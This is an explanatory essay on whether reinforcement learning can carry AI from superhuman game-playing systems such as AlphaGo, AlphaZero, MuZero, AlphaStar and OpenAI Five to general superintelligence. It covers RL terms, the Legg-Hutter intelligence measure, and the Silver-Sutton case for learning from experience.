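# From superhuman game-playing AI to general superintelligence, and the role of reinforcement learning

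## The claimed path and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning (RL), a machine tries actions, receives rewards and learns to favour the actions that earned more. RL produced the best-known game-playing programs of the past decade. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. By 2019 the company, now Google DeepMind, also had programs that played chess better than any person and the video game StarCraft II at the top level. None of these programs was useful outside the games it had practised.

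Language models are neural networks that gained their abilities differently, by learning to predict text, most of it written by people. A single model can write a poem, solve a physics problem and summarise a contract. Since 2024, AI companies have trained these models with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, and many researchers expect some combination of the two lines of work to lead to AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Ineffable Intelligence, the London company of former DeepMind researcher David Silver, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised 1.1 billion dollars from investors, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026).

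### The argument in three steps

Reduced to its bones, the case for this path runs:

1. Reinforcement learning has made systems superhuman, each in a narrow domain.
2. Training on human text has given language models breadth, but they learned what they know from people.
3. Reinforcement learning, on top of that breadth or in place of it, will make systems superhuman in general.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, tell the same story in three eras. (Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.) In the era of simulation, RL mastered closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward, but did not extend to the open-ended problems of the real world. The era of human data brought generality, but the field largely dropped learning from experience. Silver and Sutton think systems then lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaGo's successor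 AlphaZero did when it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. The third era, of experience, is supposed to recover that ability while keeping the generality. They expect agents to learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, and the data from those interactions to eventually far exceed human data.

Researchers disagree about whether to build on top of language models or put something else in place of them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants to build on them. In *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he writes that he expects AGI to need the picture of the world in the company's Gemini models, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, and specialised tools that the system can call on. Silver's company leans towards replacing language models. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls it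 an "anti-LLM" (large language model) developer that builds "superlearners". Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to make agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. The disagreement is still one of degree, since Silver and Sutton themselves count language models that improved at mathematics through RL among the first signs of the new era.

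Hardly anyone disputes the facts in step 1, but people disagree about what they imply for future progress, and in particular whether AlphaZero's mastery of chess within hours is evidence about the pace of progress outside games. Step 2 raises the question of whether a system that learned from human data can go beyond what people know. Most of the objections are to step 3. Researchers disagree over whether RL gives a language model new abilities or only brings out those it gained in pretraining, where rewards would come from in work that has no score, how much computing the training would take, and whether skill learned in mathematics or programming carries over to anything else.

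The leading role that step 3 gives to reinforcement learning is also open to doubt. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes four routes to superintelligence: more computing, larger models and more data; new kinds of algorithms; large groups of cooperating agents; and AI that improves AI. Reinforcement learning is not one of the four, although it could play a part in each.

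### Reinforcement learning on a playground slide

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes a playground slide example that is enough to introduce the vocabulary. In a version with round numbers, a child at the bottom can rest, which earns 4 points, or climb, which earns nothing. From the top, the child always slides back down, which earns 10.

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with, including the rule that assigns points, is the environment. Resting and climbing are actions, and the points are the reward. The agent's rule for choosing its next action is its policy, which textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) write as $\pi$. "Always climb" and "climb half the time" are both policies. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network to make higher-reward actions more likely.

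Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way of adding them up. The usual one is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses to set how patient the agent is. Legg and Hutter calculate that at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it lies ten steps ahead, and as little more than 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps ahead. Such an agent will in effect plan about 20 steps ahead. On the slide, always resting then has a return of 80 and always climbing has a return of about 97, so climbing is better. With a discount factor of 0.5, resting is better because it returns 8, while climbing returns less than 7.

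A value function estimates the return to expect from a given situation. For the climbing policy, with a discount factor of 0.95, the bottom of the slide has a value of 97.4 and the top 102.6. The agent can use these values to judge a single action without waiting to see what follows, by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the place where the action leads. Climbing comes to 0 + 0.95 × 102.6, or 97.4. Resting once and then climbing comes to 4 + 0.95 × 97.4, or 96.6. The comparison correctly favors climbing by a small margin, even though the climb itself earns no reward. In Go, where the only reward comes at the end of the game, a player without such an estimate would have almost no basis for choosing a move.

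The agent starts without knowing these figures and has to learn them by trial and error. If it rests first, collects its 4 points and repeats what worked, it will never learn about the 10. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and stays with it. The other explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. The explorer is far behind after 100 rounds, with 36 points against about 90, but leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds.

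### Pretraining, and how its signal differs

Training a language model begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text. At every point in the text, the model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the word that did come next. The usual penalty is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of 1%, 0.69 for 50% and 0.11 for 90%. The text covers law, cookery, computer code and most other things that people write about, and a model can only predict it well by acquiring some competence in all of them. Engineers call the resulting model, before any reinforcement learning, a base model.

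Pretraining therefore corrects the model at every word, and each correction contains the right answer, meaning the word a person wrote. A reward gives much less information. It is one number, often delayed, that grades what the system did without showing what would have been better. But it doesn't depend on human examples, so a winning move is rewarded even if no person would have played it. The text for pretraining exists beforehand, whereas in reinforcement learning the system's own behaviour produces the data, which can keep getting harder and more informative as the system improves. Silver and Sutton base much of their case on this difference, since they expect a strong agent to outgrow any fixed way of producing data.

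The contrast weakens when people assign the rewards. Developers commonly train chatbots by RL on human judgements of their answers, and Silver and Sutton argue that this restores the ceiling, because the system cannot discover a strategy that the human raters fail to appreciate. They want grounded rewards, measured from what happens in the world after an action, such as an exam result rather than a teacher's opinion of the lesson. Rewards that a program can check, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer, also avoid the raters' limits, but only for tasks with checkable answers.

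### What counts as superintelligence

Calling a system "superhuman" means little without naming the domain, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at long division. A narrow superhuman system is better than any person in one domain and weak or useless outside it. Genewein and colleagues give the most careful definitions of the broader terms in recent use. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks. This is a modest bar, but the first system to reach it will be far above the median on many tasks, because current models already beat people at many things while falling short elsewhere.

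Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and in all domains of human activity. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, do not qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the technology to that of 2010 because experts with unlimited technology could first build a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. A system that matched but did not exceed a human expert in every field would fall between AGI and ASI.

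Under this definition, the evidence for step 3 has to show both breadth and height. A famous proof is evidence of height in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several such results from 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, but in the same study they find today's models weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They also take the path beyond AGI seriously. In a later essay, *What comes after AGI?*, the study's lead author wrote that the subject is becoming one for experiment and governance (Genewein, 2026).

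### A measure of intelligence written in the terms of RL

Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on a continuum, and they take the idea of that continuum from a formula that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had published in 2007. Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

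$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. (The formula needs no discount factor, because it admits only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.) $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. In words, the score is expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with the simpler ones weighted more heavily.

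Legg and Hutter apply their measure to Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess machine. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue earns almost no reward in the others. AlphaGo would score low for the same reason. A crude program scores higher than Deep Blue by recording which action has earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeating it. This works because almost every environment has some regularity that such a program can exploit.

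Legg and Hutter say that agent, environment, action and reward are terms from reinforcement learning. They arrived at this framework by asking how a tester could tell any agent its goal without assuming that it understands language, and a reward signal was the simplest answer. Their formula scores what an agent achieves, regardless of how it acquired its skill, so a system that learned everything from books could score well. The formula therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is the way to build intelligence.

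The measure has drawn criticism on other grounds. Nobody can compute it exactly, so it is hard to turn into a practical test, as Legg and Veness conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Its extra weight on simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that rule as a foundation but approves of the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments. Genewein and colleagues do not apply the score literally, and add that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure of usefulness in this one.

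Even so, the theory bears on the choice between building on language models and replacing them. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that no computer can run. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, updates the probabilities as it observes more, and plans the actions that promise the most reward. In principle, most of the difficulty in this scheme can be handled by prediction, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that pretraining on internet-scale text is a limited approximation of that part. Planning and decision-making would then be added to the pretrained model, which is close to what Hassabis proposes. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether language models trained with reinforcement learning acquire this second part, or only some of it.

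## How the game-playing systems became superhuman, and where they stopped

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That makes roughly $10^{360}$ possible sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to check. Chess programs such as Deep Blue couldn't check every sequence either, so they looked some way ahead and scored the resulting positions with a hand-written formula. Many researchers thought Go was too complex for such a formula.

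*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo learned its judgement instead. The program needed a policy to pick out the few moves worth considering and a value function to estimate who was winning without playing the game to its end.

### AlphaGo

The team first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games on an online Go server. It predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. This is imitation, much like the pretraining of a language model.

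Reinforcement learning came next. The network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, a form of self-play. It received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then made all the winner's moves slightly more likely and all the loser's moves slightly less likely. This rule is crude because a player can win despite several bad moves, but over many games good moves appear more often on the winning side. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations for every move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

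The team then trained a value network to predict the winner from a given position. When trained on complete human games, the network memorised them and did badly on new ones, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same result. The researchers therefore had the improved policy play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on only one position from each.

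During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible sequences of moves before choosing one. It used the policy network to guide which branches it followed. At the end of a branch, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game played from there to the finish. After many such simulations, it played the move it had tried most often. The policy that imitated people guided this search better than the stronger policy from reinforcement learning. Silver and his co-authors suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

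In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016 a version with larger networks beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

The most famous moment of that match was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators first took it for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. AlphaGo's policy was first trained to copy people, so Move 37 is early evidence that a system can begin with human data and still find something that experts would have dismissed. But Hassabis thinks true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go, rather than a new strategy within it.

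### The search-and-train loop

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui used search to choose its moves in a match, but its networks learned without it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, made search part of the training and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that has two outputs. For any position $s$, it gives a probability for every move, written $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of the result. The network starts with random weights, so at first it plays at random. Training then repeats the following steps:

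1. In each position, the search runs 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, and produces improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
2. The program draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and records the result $z$ as +1 or −1.
3. Training adjusts the network so that $\mathbf{p}$ comes closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ comes closer to $z$.
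4. The improved network guides the search in the next games.

This works because looking ahead usually gives a better move than the network's first guess, even when that guess guides the search. Once the network has learned to produce the better move immediately, the same amount of search reaches further. The rules of Go, rather than the network, determine who won, which keeps the process from being circular.

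Within a simulation, the search chooses the move with the highest total of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried move $a$ so far. The rest is a bonus for exploration. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network first gave the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum under the square root counts the tries of all moves in that position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. A move gets a large bonus if the network gave it a high probability or if the search has rarely tried it, and the bonus shrinks each time the search tries that move.

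Suppose that a position has three sensible moves, the search has run 100 simulations, and $c$ is 1. The root is then 10, and the figures might look like this:

| Move | Network's probability $P$ | Tries $N$ | Average result $Q$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.60 × 10 / 80 = 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.30 × 10 / 20 = 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.10 | 0.10 × 10 / 3 = 0.333 | 0.233 |

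The next simulation tries C, although the network rated it lowest and its results so far are poor. The simulation follows C to a new position, and the network evaluates it. If the estimate is good for the player, say 0.50, the average for C rises from −0.10 to 0.10. Its total is now 0.35, so the search tries C again. If the estimate is −0.40, the average falls to −0.20, the total drops to about 0.05 and the search tries B next.

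Say that C keeps doing well, and that after 1,600 simulations the search has tried A 400 times, B 160 times and C 1,040 times. The shares of the tries become the improved probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$: 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. The network had guessed 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Training reduces the gap by minimising the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

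The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. If the network gives this position a value of 0.1 and the player goes on to win, the term is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. The middle term is the log loss used in language-model pretraining, except that the search supplies the target instead of a human writer. It is 1.74 in the example, and it would fall to 0.86 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small, which discourages memorising particular games.

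Self-play can get stuck if the program never tries anything new. AlphaGo Zero therefore added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that even unpromising moves might be tried. A new version of the network had to win at least 55% of 400 test games against the current best version before it was used to generate training games.

### Learning with and without human games

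AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days became stronger still.

| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human games in training | Yes | None |
| Training time | Several months | 3 days; 40 days for the larger version |
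| Hardware during play | 48 of Google's AI chips (TPUs), across many machines | 4 TPUs in one machine |
| Elo rating | 3,739 | 5,185 for the larger version |

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. The chip counts cover only the hardware used to play matches. Training AlphaGo Zero took 64 graphics processors just to adjust the network, plus the machines that ran the training games.

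Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that the program was powerful because it was not constrained by the limits of human knowledge. The 100–0 result alone cannot establish that, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues tested the network design separately and found that a more modern network added over 600 Elo points, and that merging the policy and value networks added about another 600.

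A fairer test kept the network design the same and changed only the source of the training data. A network trained to predict human moves played better than the self-taught one at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training, so human games did limit a network that only imitated them.

The limit is much less clear for a network that starts with human games and continues with self-play. AlphaGo Master used the same training loop and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned from human games and kept some hand-made features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not limit it to human level. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11, which suggests that the human material was unnecessary and perhaps a mild handicap. The computer scientist Satinder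 Singh made a broader claim in a comment quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), writing that systems trained by reinforcement learning can far outperform systems that depend on what people know. The result against pure imitation supports him, but the result against Master supports only a smaller claim, and both results come from Go alone.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go, including standard corner sequences that professionals had worked out, and it later played new variations more often than the known ones. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", long chases that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

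The trained network also still depended on search. When it played its first choice of move without searching, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. Searching during play added more than 2,000 points.

### Other board games, and games without given rules

AlphaGo Zero still used some facts about Go. For example, it expanded its training data by rotating and mirroring the board, which doesn't work in chess because pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which dropped these tricks and allowed for draws. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same algorithm and almost the same settings, though the team trained a separate network for each game.

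In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. After training finished, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing the rest. It overtook the shogi champion Elmo in less than two hours and then won 90 of 100 games against it, losing eight. These times are a poor measure of how much practice the program needed, because it generated its games on 5,000 TPUs and played 44 million games of chess during the full nine-hour run. During play, it examined 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, which suggests that learned judgement had replaced much of the brute-force calculation.

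AlphaZero's search needed the rules of the game to determine which moves were legal, what the board would look like after a move and when the game was over. In most practical problems, nobody can supply such rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced MuZero, which learns a world model, a model that predicts what will follow from an action.

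MuZero converts what it observes, such as the board or the screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. For each action the search considers, the model predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. It also predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero does from a board position. The search can therefore run entirely on the model's predictions. To train the model, the team took stretches of actual play and ran it forward five steps with the actions MuZero had taken. They then adjusted it to predict the search's recommended moves, the values and the rewards. The hidden state does not have to resemble a board, so the model can ignore details that do not help with planning.

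MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. The same method set a record on 57 Atari video games, where programs that plan ahead had previously done worse than programs that learn to react. In Go, MuZero kept up with a program that had the true rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds per move after training with searches of a tenth of a second. In the Atari games, searching beyond about 100 simulations didn't help, probably because MuZero's learned models of those games were less accurate.

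MuZero still needed a simulator. It plans with its own model, but it learns that model by playing the real game. Schrittwieser and colleagues designed one version to use less experience, and it still used 200 million frames per Atari game, about 39 days of continuous play. They did not test MuZero on games with hidden information, such as poker.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

In the video game StarCraft II, each player builds a base and commands an army. Unlike Go players, who see the whole board, StarCraft II players see enemy units only when those units are near their own. A match involves thousands of actions in about ten minutes, with around $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) presents AlphaStar, the system DeepMind built for this game. Its policy network has a memory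 of what it has observed so far and chooses actions directly, without tree search.

AlphaStar relied heavily on human games. It first learned to imitate the players in 971,000 recorded matches, all from the top 22% of the rankings. This alone put it above 84% of ranked players. The reinforcement learning that followed penalized AlphaStar for departing from its imitation policy, and in some games gave it extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human match.

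Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical. They give the example of a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might be better in the long run, but the policy would first have to take a precise series of steps to build them and then learn to use them. Partial attempts make it lose more often, so trial and error keeps pushing it back to ground units. Human games show that a strategy with aircraft exists and roughly how to carry it out. AlphaGo Zero had learned without human games, but its search could test alternative moves before playing one.

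Self-play also has a weakness in StarCraft. As in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that practises only against its latest self can cycle through such strategies forever without improving. The team therefore created a league of opponents, adding frozen copies of its agents during training until the league had almost 900 members.

The league had three kinds of agent. The main agents, which later played people, trained against themselves and past members of the league. Main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole. Neither exploiter had to be a good all-round player, since its role was to expose flaws for the main agents to fix.

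Main agents met difficult opponents more often. One rule for choosing opponents gave each a weight of $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's probability of beating that opponent, so an opponent that always lost was never chosen. A larger $p$ favors the hardest opponents more. With $p = 2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats nine times out of ten.

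The league trained for 44 days. Each of its 12 learning agents used 32 TPUs and ran 16,000 matches at a time. AlphaStar then played under anonymous accounts on the game's official server, with limits on its speed and a restricted view of the map to make the contest fairer. It reached Grandmaster, the highest tier, and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players. This was a great achievement but weaker than AlphaZero's, since up to about 180 of those players may have been better. The anonymous matches also did not test whether people who played AlphaStar repeatedly could learn to exploit it.

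OpenAI, meanwhile, worked on Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which players also see only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its system, OpenAI Five, which makes around 20,000 decisions in a match of about 45 minutes, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

With so many decisions, the discount factor has to be very close to 1. OpenAI Five acts every 0.133 seconds, so the factor of 0.95 from the slide example would give it a horizon of less than three seconds. Its developers used about 0.9993, which gives a horizon of about three minutes. A skilled agent won more often after further training with a horizon of six to twelve minutes, which indicates that reinforcement learning can connect an action with a reward thousands of steps later.

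OpenAI Five played 80% of its practice games against its current self and the rest against older versions. It needed no recordings of human matches, but at the start of the project its developers used their knowledge of the game to write a reward that gave points for things like collecting resources, as well as for winning. They found these additional rewards important for successful training. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including the order in which characters buy equipment.

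OpenAI Five learned from about 2 million frames every two seconds, which is more than 18 hours of play at the game's 30 frames a second. It trained for 180 days, spread over ten months. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The developers then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That figure counts 3,140 games that the human teams abandoned, often because they were losing. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

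These results came from a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 characters, and the developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. It also received the state of the game as data and could take in all of it at every step, while a human player has to look around the map and click on things to get information.

### What the games supplied

All of these systems benefited from conditions that are rare outside games. The most basic is that the rules stay the same, so what worked in the millionth practice game still works in the match. Dota 2 was a partial exception, since its publisher kept releasing new versions. OpenAI's engineers also changed their own software, and performed over twenty "surgeries" to adapt the half-trained network to the changes. Afterwards they trained a new network on only the final versions of the game and software.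 It took about a fifth of the computing and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Some of that gain came from what the engineers had learned in the meantime, but Berner and colleagues also found that the repeatedly altered network had stopped improving at a lower level of skill.

A game can also be simulated perfectly. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because a computer can run many copies of Go at once, much faster than people play, and losing does no damage. A company cannot test a million strategies on its customers, because some of them could ruin it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a drug designed with AI still has to go through trials in real time.

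A game also ends with a clear winner. In Go, the rules determine the reward from the final position, so nobody has to judge how well the winner played. In Dota 2, the result came so late that OpenAI's team added rewards of its own. Outside games, people often disagree about what should count as success.

Finally, self-play provides an opponent of the right strength. An agent learns little from opponents much stronger or weaker than itself. When it plays against itself, it always has an equal, and the opponent improves as the agent does. In StarCraft, arranging this took a whole league of agents. A scientist looking for a new material has no such opponent, and nothing guarantees that the next problem will be only slightly harder than the last.

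Researchers were optimistic that their methods would work more widely. Berner and colleagues hypothesised that theirs could solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams, as long as computers could simulate hundreds of thousands of copies at once. That covers many games but leaves out most human work. Google DeepMind (2019) expected that the methods behind AlphaStar could apply to many other domains. Silver, who helped lead that project, later wrote with Sutton that such agents "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality.

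Reinforcement learning has also worked on some tasks outside games. Silver and Sutton list a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube and a system that managed the cooling of data centres among its earlier successes. Like games, these tasks had a simulator and a clear reward. Formal mathematics offers something similar, because a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind applied AlphaZero's methods to it in AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design.

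## The case for learning from experience alone

Reinforcement learning on games produced skill at games and little else. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the games rather than the method. They hypothesize that the abilities that make up intelligence can all be understood as ways for an agent to maximize reward. Go is a simple environment, so an agent trained to win needs only Go skills. In an environment as complex as the natural world, an agent with an equally simple goal would need perception, memory, language and much else.

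Their main example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose hiding places, remember those places and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might likewise benefit from understanding language, because what people nearby say could help it predict the next mess.

Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will emerge without each needing its own reward. This is a stronger claim than that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, for instance by giving points for every grammatical sentence. They also expect similar abilities to emerge under many different rewards, since a squirrel that maximised its survival time would need much the same skills as one that minimised hunger. Their evidence comes from Go, where researchers had once treated openings,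 tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero was rewarded only for winning and learned all three together.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), argued that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its defenders offer no specific evidence for it, only behaviour consistent with it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that it also overlaps with radical behaviourism in psychology and fails to explain language, generalisation or imitation.

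Even if the hypothesis is true, it leaves open how to build the agent it describes, one that is already good at maximising reward, perhaps using undiscovered algorithms. Pretraining on human text could turn out to be the best way to do so. Silver and colleagues also accept that some knowledge has to come before experience, since a newborn gazelle can't learn by trial and error to run from lions. The case for experience rests more on the same paper's conjecture that an agent learning effectively by trial and error in a rich environment would develop general intelligence. They prefer trial and error because they consider it the most general and scalable way to maximise reward.

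### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) bases his faith in scalable methods on a pattern he sees across 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computing, which keeps getting cheaper.

Most computer chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when a machine relying on massive search beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He wants agents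 that can "discover like we can", and thinks that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

Language models fit this lesson only partly. Nobody wrote the rules of grammar into them, and their training uses enormous amounts of computing, but they learn from human knowledge. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that they are both a positive and a negative example, because the internet let them scale but its finite size will eventually hold them back. The 2019 essay only weakly supports the negative half of that judgement, because its examples concern knowledge that researchers built in by hand, not knowledge that a network extracted from text.

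### Why imitation might have a ceiling

In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but argue that no existing text contains new theorems or technologies, because these lie beyond what people understand. They also expect AI developers to use up most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, and believe that progress from human data alone is already slowing.

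Sutton has since also argued that generative AI is good at imitation but cannot make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, 2026). In his view, discovery requires a system to produce variations, test them and keep the best.

Silver and Sutton want to replace human text with experience, which can keep pace with an agent's ability because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never would. A fixed supply of artificial exercises would not be enough, since a model that can solve every problem an arithmetic program generates has nothing left to learn from it. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at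 the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can become the main source of data, but weak evidence that AI can do without human data, since it started from human proofs.

### The four proposals

Silver and Sutton first propose that agents should have long streams of experience. A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. A health agent connected to a user's watch could follow sleep, exercise and diet for months and adapt its advice to what had worked. It could also recommend steps that have no immediate benefit, or even make things worse at first, if they help in the long run.

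They also want agents to act on the world and observe it directly, instead of only exchanging text with people. An agent can run code and see whether it works, operate a computer through the same screen a person uses, or control a telescope or a robotic arm in a laboratory. This way, it might find strategies no person would have thought to demonstrate.

Their third proposal is to take rewards from the consequences of these actions. Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible signals, including costs, error rates, exam results and energy consumption. People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting what happened to them. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, but an expert who approves the recipe is only guessing. Users would help select and combine the signals, though that leaves hard questions about how to specify a goal and whether the resulting agent would be safe.

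The last proposal concerns reasoning. Language models mostly reason in words, imitating human thought. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for reasoning, and expect agents to discover more efficient ones. They also worry that models inherit human errors. A model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. Silver has since made the same point about a model from a society that believed the earth was flat. An agent could test inherited assumptions by building a world model that predicts, for example, how a user's heart rate would change after the agent recommended joining a gym. It would plan with these predictions and correct the model when they were wrong.

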